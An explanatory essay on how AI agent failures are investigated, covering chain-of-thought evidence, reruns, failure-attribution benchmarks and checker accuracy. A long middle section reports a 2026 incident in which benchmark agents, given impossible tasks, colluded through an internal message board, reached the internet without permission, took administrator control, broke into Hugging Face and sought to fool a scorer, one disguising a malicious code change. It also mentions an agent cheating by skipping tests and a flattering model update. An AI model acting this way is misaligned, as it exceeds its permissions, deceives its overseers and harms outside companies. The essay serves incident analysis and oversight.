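Some providers give customers a summary of the chain of thought instead of the text itself, for understandable reasons. Davies and Bearman point out that competitors could use the raw text to train their own models, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

Suppose the raw reasoning on the floor claim runs to 600 words and mentions that the rules call for strictness on floors, but the summary is only "Compared the invoice with the exclusion for gradual damage." An investigator who has only this summary can't tell whether the line about strictness was missing from the reasoning or only from the summary. She also can't test the reasoning by deleting or rewording parts of it, or tell how much reasoning there was.

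Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw chains of thought to qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. They don't list insurers with a single disputed claim. Several developers have already shared raw chains of thought with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in a pilot assessment.

### Is imperfect reasoning still useful evidence?

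*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour. For the best models, seeing the explanation corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The conclusion was the same for chains of thought. An explanation with no connection to how the model reaches its answers would be unlikely to help this much, but even the best models' explanations left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

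The chain of thought is most valuable when it contains something incriminating. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. If the claims agent's reasoning contained "decline this, because floor claims annoy the manager", the insurer would have a strong lead. Finding no such sentence would be much weaker evidence that the manager's email had no effect.

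How much the chain of thought adds also depends on the task. OpenAI found that monitors were substantially better at catching cheating on programming tasks when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the actions. Gema and colleagues found almost no benefit for recognising answers that followed the user's preference. Their stronger monitor scored 0.71 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the chain of thought raised this by less than 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came through a tool. A plausible explanation is that cheating on a programming task takes some planning, which tends to appear in the chain of thought, whereas a model can lean towards someone's preference without working anything out. An agent that is slightly too strict about floors looks more like the second case.

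### Why does the same run come out differently?

An investigator can change a suspected influence and run the claim again instead of relying on the agent's explanation. But the agent's outputs vary even when nothing has changed, and its explanations of them can too, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes. The paper warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence that an explanation is faithful.

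The main reason is sampling. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If "decline" has a probability of 60% and "refer" has 40%, the agent will refer the claim in about two runs out of five. The insurer can set the software to always pick the most probable token, but some variation may remain.

This is because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, if a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. But adding the two 0.4s first would give 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Model providers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but they can change which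 token the model picks when two are almost tied. The rest of the model's output then builds on a different text.

Further differences arise over time. The provider may have withdrawn the model or replaced it under the same product name. Someone may have corrected a record in the policy database, and the website the agent consulted may have changed.

Deterministic inference removes the variation caused by randomness and rounding. The software fixes the random choices and always adds numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, which usually makes it slower. The same model, software, hardware and input then produce the same output every time, so an auditor can check that a logged output came from the stated model and input.

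Deterministic inference can't restore a withdrawn model or recover parts of an input that nobody stored. It also does little to explain a decision. If "decline" had a probability of 51% and "refer" had 49%, a system that always takes the most probable token would decline the claim in all twenty reruns. The decision would look firm, though the two options were almost equally likely. To find out how close it was, the investigator needs the variation between runs that deterministic inference removes.

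To recreate the outside world in a rerun, the investigator can feed the agent the tool results stored in the original trace. This also prevents the rerun from paying a claim twice. It works until the agent requests something it didn't request the first time, such as the plumber's phone number. The trace contains no result for that call, so the investigator needs a copy of the insurer's systems from the time, or has to invent a reply.

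### Correcting one step and running it twenty times

Suppose the insurer now accepts that its agent should have asked the plumber how long the joint had been leaking. An investigator notices that at step 5, the model summarised the invoice as "long-term corrosion", although the invoice said only "replaced corroded joint". She wants to know whether this contributed to the agent's failure to ask.

She keeps everything before step 5, replaces the summary with the exact wording of the invoice, and lets the agent continue from there 20 times. She also lets it continue 20 times from the same point with the original summary. The results, which are invented, look like this:

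| Summary at step 5 | Agent asks the plumber | Agent declines |
|---|---|---|
| Original ("long-term corrosion") | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Corrected ("replaced corroded joint") | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The correction raises the success rate from 20% to 75%. If it made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 800 such experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain, and anything from about 30 to 80 percentage points would fit these results. If the counts had been 9 and 12, the investigator would have learned very little, because chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

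Even with the mistake in the summary, the agent asks the plumber in one run out of five. Without the 20 runs with the original summary, she wouldn't know this, and she might conclude from one successful rerun with the corrected summary that she had found the cause.

This is better evidence than the chain of thought, because it measures how the summary affected the agent's behaviour. It still doesn't prove that the correction would have changed the original refusal. The agent declines in a quarter of the corrected runs, so it might have declined the original claim anyway. There may also be other causes, such as the word "seeping" on the form. To test that, she would have to change the form and rerun the claim from the beginning.

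The result also depends on how she words the correction, which should change only what was wrong with the step. If she had written "sudden failure of a corroded joint", she would have given the agent a conclusion that the invoice didn't support, and the agent would probably have succeeded more often.

### Which step was the decisive one?

Replaying a 30-step trace this way would require writing 30 corrections and running 600 continuations, plus the runs for comparison. Most investigators will first want to narrow down the possible causes. Methods for failure attribution (identifying the step or component that caused a run to fail) are usually designed to do this by analysing the trace without rerunning anything.

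*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. In its example, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking table at step 12, another used it to compare the two lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five. The correct answer was six. The table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it, but the agent at step 16 included *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*.

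DeFA identified step 16, where the agent misread a table, as the decisive error. The table itself, supplied at step 12, was accurate. The mistake became visible at step 19, which only passed on a wrong count. To find the error, DeFA had a language model identify which steps used which earlier results, mark suspicious steps and trace their effects through the run. The model then predicted, without rerunning anything, whether correcting each suspicious step would have made the run succeed.

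Researchers usually test such methods on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Each run has labels for the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step. Of the runs, 126 come from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones. The runs from hand-built systems are harder, averaging about 29 steps compared with about 9 for the others.

The benchmark came with three simple methods, in which a model reads the whole trace at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly halves the part it searches. They did poorly with the models of the time. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, repeated them with the older model GPT-4o, which found the right step in 15 to 22% of the shorter traces and 5 to 14% of the longer ones. Picking one of nine steps at random would succeed 11% of the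 time.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues give one reason this is hard. In one of the benchmark's runs, a wrong click at step 12 took the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent spent later steps on failed attempts to recover. Those attempts look worse than the wrong click, so a method that scores each step separately tends to choose a step after the original mistake.

Newer methods do much better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a filter called DuoTrace, which learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It selects the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. A language model then reads only this selection. This helps because accuracy tends to fall as traces get longer. The best results came from combining DuoTrace with CORRECT,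 an existing attribution method:

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted directly | 44.6% | 16.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CORRECT alone | 62.5% | 41.9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DeFA, using the model GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |

So even these methods get the step wrong about half the time. On the longer traces, where an investigator most needs help, CORRECT with DuoTrace found the right step in only 31% of cases.

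Some of the progress comes from better models rather than better methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 5 directly, and it found the right step in 51% of the shorter traces and 36% of the longer ones. But the percentages for the longer traces are consistent with a sample of only 28, in which case a single trace would change the score by almost four points.

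An investigator who plans to read the neighbouring steps anyway may not need the exact one. With GLM-5.2, DeFA came within three steps of the labelled error in 71.7% of cases. The simplest method, reading the whole trace at once, did so in 68.5%, though it found the exact step in only 17.9%. With another model, it slightly outperformed DeFA on the three-step measure. The simple method therefore looks more useful than its exact-step score suggests, but the three-step measure is lenient because three steps either side can cover most of a nine-step trace.

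Zheng and colleagues also found that a model's text may leave out some of what the model has computed. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to find the failing step from the internal activity of small models. A 7-billion-parameter model named the right step in 13% of the shorter traces when it answered directly, while the probe found it in 48%. The probes had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model hadn't, so part of this gap may come from patterns in the benchmark's labels. But the result fits the evidence on chains of thought, which also leave out things that affect the answer.

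### Is there always one decisive step?

Suppose the agent forgets to deduct the policyholder's £250 share from a payment and also counts one repair twice. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves the payment wrong. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by defining the target as the smallest set of steps whose correction would give the expected result. Here, that set contains two steps. When a step is corrected, earlier steps stay as they were and later ones can adapt.

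The definition is too broad if taken literally, because it allows any replacement for a step. Replacing the step that calculates the payment with one that already contains the right amount would fix the run with a single correction, despite both mistakes. Deng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. A workable definition has to limit corrections to what the agent could have done with the information it had.

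In practice, Rafi and colleagues mostly look for one step, because each label in Who&When marks only one. FALAT's best results were 46.0% on the shorter traces and 29.1% on the longer ones.

Replay results are also hard to interpret because a correction usually changes the probability of success rather than guaranteeing it. In the invented example, correcting the summary at step 5 raised the success rate to 75%. Suppose correcting an earlier mistake at step 3 would raise it to 55%. The decisive error is step 3 if "rescued" means that more than half of reruns succeed, but step 5 if it means that at least 70% do. The definition sets no threshold, so two careful investigators could agree on the facts and still choose different steps.

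This makes it important to know how often annotators agree. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues describe step labels as costly and often ambiguous, partly because choosing the step may require subject expertise. If two experts chose the same step in only 70% of traces, a method that scored 50% against one of them would be closer to human performance than it looks. The score alone doesn't distinguish a method's mistakes from reasonable differences from the label.

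A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, reduces the uncertainty by deliberately inserting errors into runs, so their locations are known. On 300 of its text traces, DeFA found the right step in 80.3% of cases, compared with 69.7% for reading the whole trace at once. The higher scores may mean that the labels are more reliable, or that inserted errors are easier to spot than natural ones. Some traces still have more than one accepted answer.

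The cause of a failure sometimes lies outside the steps of the run. Ezell and colleagues separate an agent's errors in understanding, deciding and acting from the conditions that lead to them, such as its training, its standing instructions, the software around the model, and the tools and information available to it. For example, if the software around the model cuts the last page off a builder's report, the first wrong step in the trace may be the model's estimate of the damage. Correcting that estimate could fix this run, but the software would cut off the next report too.

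Training is even harder to trace. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected that several training changes had each looked beneficial but together caused the problem. A trace of one of those conversations would contain the flattering reply but not the training changes. Ezell and colleagues therefore want investigators to have access to the system, its documentation and information about its tools, as well as the logs.

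## How much could investigators reconstruct after real incidents?

Investigators got some of this access in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside researchers each published a reconstruction, so readers can compare what each could establish from the records it had.

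OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it meant each agent to work alone. Many tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal server for supplying software packages. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

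### What Hugging Face could recover

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after cutting off the attacker. By then, the company had used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and had worked out the sequence of the attack and which credentials the attacker had touched. It knew that the attacker was an autonomous system of AI agents, but not which model powered them or who was running them. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement.

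A fuller timeline followed in late July. Its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions spanned about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

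Hugging Face's own logs would have contained little about the first two days, because the agents were then working from someone else's computing environment, which they had taken over. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment and matched the commands in them with entries in its own logs. Much of the reconstruction therefore depends on records that Hugging Face could not have counted on obtaining.

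An action that appears in both sets of logs is hard to dispute. But Hugging Face describes the 17,600 actions as those it was able to recover, and it got only part of the logs from the outside environment, so nobody can calculate what percentage of the agents' actions it recovered.

Investigators also could not be sure of the agents' purpose from their actions alone. Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' chains of thought, concluded that the main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. They had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it picked one main motive for each agent,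 it chose the scorer for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%.

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives are often hard to separate. Hugging Face's explanation was probably half right. The chains of thought supplied the rest, though they can also leave out what drove a decision.

### How the companies made the connection

OpenAI had its own evidence long before it knew about the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions on which its staff noticed something:

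| Date | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no action |
| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had gained administrator control of the server | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
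| 19 July | Unusual account activity linked to ExploitGym | Stopped the evaluation and investigated |

By 27 June, the monitoring had worked and responders had correctly identified the source. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realize the message board existed or understand why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. Better records would have made little difference, because someone had already read the relevant ones and decided to continue.

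On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July.) Three days later, while following up the newest alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

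Neither company had identified the culprit from its own records. They succeeded when they compared their records and found the same credentials, server name and account in both. These details worked like an unplanned shared trace identifier, and the companies found the match only because one happened to call the other.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for the research non-profit METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits between the end of July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, 1.2 million entries from the message board (mostly fragments of files), and access to its staff, nine of whom they interviewed in some depth. It also gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but did not pay them.

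OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The company let them quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the version they wrote for OpenAI, so they had to paraphrase the rest. They say that, except where noted, the removals didn't affect anything important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

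The first visit was meant to be the only one. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received another 200 or so, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, they worked out that this selection contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and put the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied the nearly 1,200 ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that had touched the main message board.

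The larger set added detail and also changed the investigators' conclusions. One name kept appearing on the board, and for the first two visits they thought it referred to a phase of a joint project. With the larger set, they discovered that it belonged to an agent that, while active, had handed out about a tenth of all assignments on the board. If they had stopped after the first visit as planned, their account of who was coordinating whom would probably have been wrong.

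### How did they know what was missing?

The investigators estimated how complete the transcripts were by checking them against a second record, the message board. They randomly selected 100 messages that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, excluding file fragments. For each message, an AI model searched all the transcripts for the agent that wrote it and the exact tool call that posted it. The invented insurer could similarly pick 100 payments from its bank statement and look for the run that made each one.

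The model found the exact tool call for 93 messages. For another six it found an agent that had probably written the message, or a script that had probably sent it, but not the action itself. It found no author for the last one. (The categories in the report's more detailed breakdown add up to 101, so it seems to count one message twice.)

Since 99 of the 100 messages seemed to come from agents in the set, the investigators believe these agents were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. But some transcripts ended too early, and others were missing a stretch because the agent's working environment had been reset. The investigators therefore estimate that their transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity. A separate estimate of the losses from resets was 3 to 4%, which is consistent with this.

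With a sample of only 100 messages, 93 successes are consistent with a true share of about 86 to 97%, even if the model traced every message correctly. The estimate also covers only the main message board. Agents exchanged some files through outside services and other parts of the server, and an agent that joined the attack without using the board couldn't have appeared in the sample. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the messages that passed through the server in unauthorised ways. The investigators found this plausible but didn't check it carefully.

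Some of the entries the investigators did have were also unreliable. Agents had altered some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests, and the investigators can't rule out alterations that were harder to spot.

The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed much on the message board, but the late discovery weakened the evidence on this point. Agents had gained administrator access to the server by 19 July, and OpenAI didn't copy the board's contents until 20 July, so the copy would include any changes they made in between. If an outside witness had held fingerprints of the earlier entries, the investigators could have determined whether agents had changed them.

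### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. This is a serious gap when hundreds of agents are copying one another, because the order of events shows which agent discovered something and which ones repeated it.

The investigators filled the gap by finding moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example because it had asked its computer for the date. They then spaced the steps between those moments evenly in time. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:20 at step 140, they would place step 110 at 10:05.

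To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to occur close together, so the test mostly measures accuracy in the parts of a run where estimating is easy. OpenAI also looked up the correct times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. The estimates are accurate enough to establish that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, but not always accurate enough to establish which of two agents acted first.

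### Can AI models be trusted to read the transcripts?

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, the length of dozens of novels. Three investigators couldn't read 1,300 of them in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search the whole set for twelve kinds of behaviour. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had little time to read the analysis from some of the searches.

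The AI readers made mistakes that nobody caught for some time. One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. More subtly, the readers tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the AI reader's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

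GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident and accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators never caught it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

The investigators believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But there was so much material that without AI readers, nearly all of it would have gone unread. Some of the AI readers' findings deserve more trust than others because they are easier to check. A person can confirm that an agent wrote a particular message by opening the transcript, but would have to repeat the entire search to confirm that no agent did something. For instance, the investigators found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, but they say their searches can't rule out clearer cases, especially if there were only a few.

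Both investigations had trouble getting access to a suitable model. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. Its disclosure doesn't include an error rate. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters at OpenAI until the company switched them off. OpenAI also let them use the model up to ten times as fast as it originally allowed. The $400,000 in credits works out at about $300 per transcript, which is far too much to spend on most disputes over a kitchen floor.

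### How long did it take to notice?

Hugging Face cut the agents off about two and a half days after they entered its production systems on 11 July. This happened over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests it thinks it could have reacted sooner. OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved nine days after 11 July, and more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June.

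Australia's Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, was accessed on 18 June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July also concerned earlier evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contained another 2026 incident within an hour.

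These delays measure different things. Containing an incident within an hour depends on someone watching, or on software that stops a run automatically, and can happen before anyone understands the cause. In the Medicare case, at least six weeks passed before OpenAI knew, and then at least another ten days, possibly almost six weeks, before it told the government. Better tracing might have shortened the first delay, but the second depended on what OpenAI did with information it already had.

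### Which questions did the investigations answer?

All three investigations were most successful at reconstructing what happened. Hugging Face could describe the attack on its own systems, OpenAI added the events in its network since May, and Wijk and colleagues explained how the agents had worked together. But the investigators don't know why many of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They suspect that an unidentified outside process ended the agents' runs.

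The agents' compliance with the rules was unusually easy to judge because their instructions limited them to one specified weakness in each target, and breaking into another company was plainly outside that limit. In a small sample of transcripts, agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning, and one refused to take part.

Wijk and colleagues explained more than anyone else about why the agents acted as they did, but mainly by reporting the agents' stated reasons and the conditions that encouraged them, such as the impossible tasks. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also couldn't test a suspected cause by changing it and running the agents again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind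 about 95% of them.

Hugging Face couldn't initially establish who was responsible, and the match of 20 July identified only the company. Responsibility within OpenAI is much less clear. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or its response, so the public account of the decision not to stop the run on 27 June comes from OpenAI. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, but a better trace couldn't answer that question.

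METR had already set out what a fuller investigation would need, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They should have complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened. They should be able to interview staff and search the training data, for example to check how often similar incidents occurred during training. Ideally, someone would retrain the model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months.

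The team at OpenAI had the interviews and most of the transcripts, but not the main model or its training data. OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so outsiders could still run those experiments if the company let them.

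## How far can checking results replace a trace?

The investigations at Hugging Face and OpenAI took days of skilled work on a single incident. The invented insurer can't do that for every claim, and often it only needs to know whether the decision was right. It can check this by comparing the outcome with a standard of correctness. A checker is anything that makes this comparison, whether a test, a rule, a person or a model.

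### Ways to check an outcome

For the burst-pipe claim, the insurer can check its own systems to see that the claim is marked as paid, £2,150 has left the account, and nothing else has changed. τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, works in much the same way. According to *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), it compares the final database and the agent's messages to the customer with criteria that people wrote by hand. The 93 tasks in the paper's sample had 1,145 such criteria.

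Someone therefore has to work out the right end state for each task beforehand. That is feasible for a fixed set of test tasks, but for live claims it would mean deciding every claim twice. A task may also have more than one right end state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found in *Beyond Task Completion* that the database check in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, sometimes fails an agent for a legitimate solution that the task's designers hadn't foreseen.

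If the agent writes software, the checker can run it. In SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, each problem is a real bug or missing feature. Some tests fail on the original code and pass after the fix, while others pass before and after, to confirm that the fix hasn't broken anything. The tests need to accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one, which is difficult.

A reference answer is a correct answer stored in advance, such as the amount an experienced claims handler would pay. It works well for amounts and dates. A letter explaining a refusal has no single correct wording, so the insurer could instead write a rubric with items such as "the letter names the exclusion" and "the letter explains how to complain". A judge model, which is a language model used as a checker, could then mark each item. The judge model may need other evidence too. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026),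 a benchmark for agents that work with images, the judge model receives the criteria for completing the task and a list of what changed in the database.

People can also review outcomes, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), nine graduate students labeled 931 runs by phone agents as successes or failures. Two students judging the same run agreed 88.4% of the time, even though the tasks were ordinary ones in Android apps and the students could see every screenshot.

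The remaining option is to wait for the consequences of a decision. Weeks later, the policyholder may complain, the ceiling may leak again, or an ombudsman may overturn the refusal. Such consequences are close to what the insurer cares about, and nobody has to predict the right answer in advance. But they reveal some errors more reliably than others. Policyholders have a reason to complain when the agent wrongly declines a claim but not when it overpays, so an insurer that judged its agent by complaints alone would overrate an overly generous one.

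Some claims have no agreed answer to check against. The policy on the warped kitchen floor excludes gradual leaks but doesn't specify how many days make a leak gradual, so two experienced handlers could disagree about a leak that lasted two days. A checker can then measure only how often the agent agrees with a particular handler. The insurer could make the outcome checkable by setting a limit of, say, 14 days, but the correct answer would then depend on the limit it chose.

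### The arithmetic of an imperfect checker

A checker can make two kinds of mistake, so it needs two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of right outcomes that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong outcomes that it fails. Suppose the insurer's agent decides 700 of 1,000 claims correctly, and the checker has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.70:

| | Checker passes | Checker fails | Total |
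|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 686 | 14 | 700 |
| Wrong decision | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 776 | 224 | 1,000 |

The insurer sees only the bottom row, so it would report a success rate of 77.6% when the true rate is 70%. About 12% of the passes (90 of 776) are wrong.

If the insurer knows the checker's sensitivity and specificity, it can work backwards. Passes come from right decisions that the checker accepts and wrong decisions that it misses, so

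pass rate = sensitivity × true success + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true success).

Solving this for true success gives

true success = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the corrected success rate is (0.776 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.476 / 0.68 = 0.70. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models and shows that the raw pass rate can be too low as well as too high. With this checker, the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below about 94%, because there are then enough wrong decisions that the ones it passes outnumber the right decisions it rejects. Above that, it rejects more right decisions than it passes wrong ones, and the raw rate is slightly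 too low.

The insurer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label some claims that the checker has also judged. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labelled cases to get a 95% confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. If the insurer labelled 100 right and 100 wrong decisions and found the rates above, their method would put the true success rate between roughly 64% and 77%. The correction also estimates only how many passes are wrong, about 90 here, without identifying which ones.

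*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes two ways the correction can go wrong. One is that the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, can be small. If the denominator is 0.68, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate shifts the corrected figure by about 1.5 points. If it is 0.1, the same error would shift the figure by ten points. Fiedler found a value of 0.09 for one judge model marking another model's answers to biology questions, and the uncertainty range included zero, the value for a checker that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

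The other problem is that the checker's error rates can change after they are measured. Suppose the insurer installs a new version of the agent that is no more accurate but explains its mistakes more persuasively, so that the checker's specificity falls to 0.60. The pass rate rises to 80.6%, and the correction with the old specificity gives a true success rate of 74%. The insurer would report a false improvement of four points. Fiedler's biology questions produced a worse case, in which the corrected comparison gave high confidence that the less accurate of two models was the better one. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction remains valid when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, but only if the checker's error rates stay the same. A new version of the agent or a new type of data, such as photographs, can change those rates.

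### What one success says about the next run

Even a perfect check of a result covers only one run, and the next run may turn out differently. If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs, eight independent runs will all succeed only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Eight successes in a row also do not establish a 90% success rate, because an agent with a 69% success rate would succeed eight times in a row about one time in twenty.

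These figures assume that every run has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Cao and colleagues had agents attempt each task four times. With GPT-5, 79% of runs on online-shopping tasks succeeded. All four attempts succeeded on 58% of tasks, and at least one succeeded on 92%. If each run had had an independent 79% chance of success, those figures would have been 39% and nearly 100%. So the agent completed some tasks quite reliably, and others rarely or never.

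Two agents that are each right 90% of the time could therefore fail in very different ways. One might fail at random on any claim, while the other always fails on the same tenth of claims, such as those with two policyholders. Running each agent repeatedly on the same claims in a copy of the insurer's systems would distinguish them. The second agent is probably easier to fix, but until it is fixed, resubmitting one of those claims won't help the policyholder.

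### Tests that fail correct work

Software tests can be flawed, even though they might seem the most objective kind of checker. For years developers cited SWE-bench scores as evidence of progress in coding. In 2024 OpenAI created a version called SWE-bench Verified by having experts filter out faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published in February 2026, reports an audit of 138 problems from that version, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. At least 59.4% of them had material flaws in the tests or the description.

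OpenAI had chosen those 138 because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the percentage doesn't apply to all 500 problems. If every problem outside the audit were sound, about 16% of the whole set would be flawed. Such flaws matter more as agents improve, because once agents can solve nearly all the sound problems, a growing share of their remaining failures comes from the checker.

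The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that only one particular implementation could pass. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. An agent could fix the bug and still fail because it had given the function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

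OpenAI also found errors in the other direction. All the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so those problems were probably in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Its chain of thought for one of them included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced the parameter the hidden tests required.

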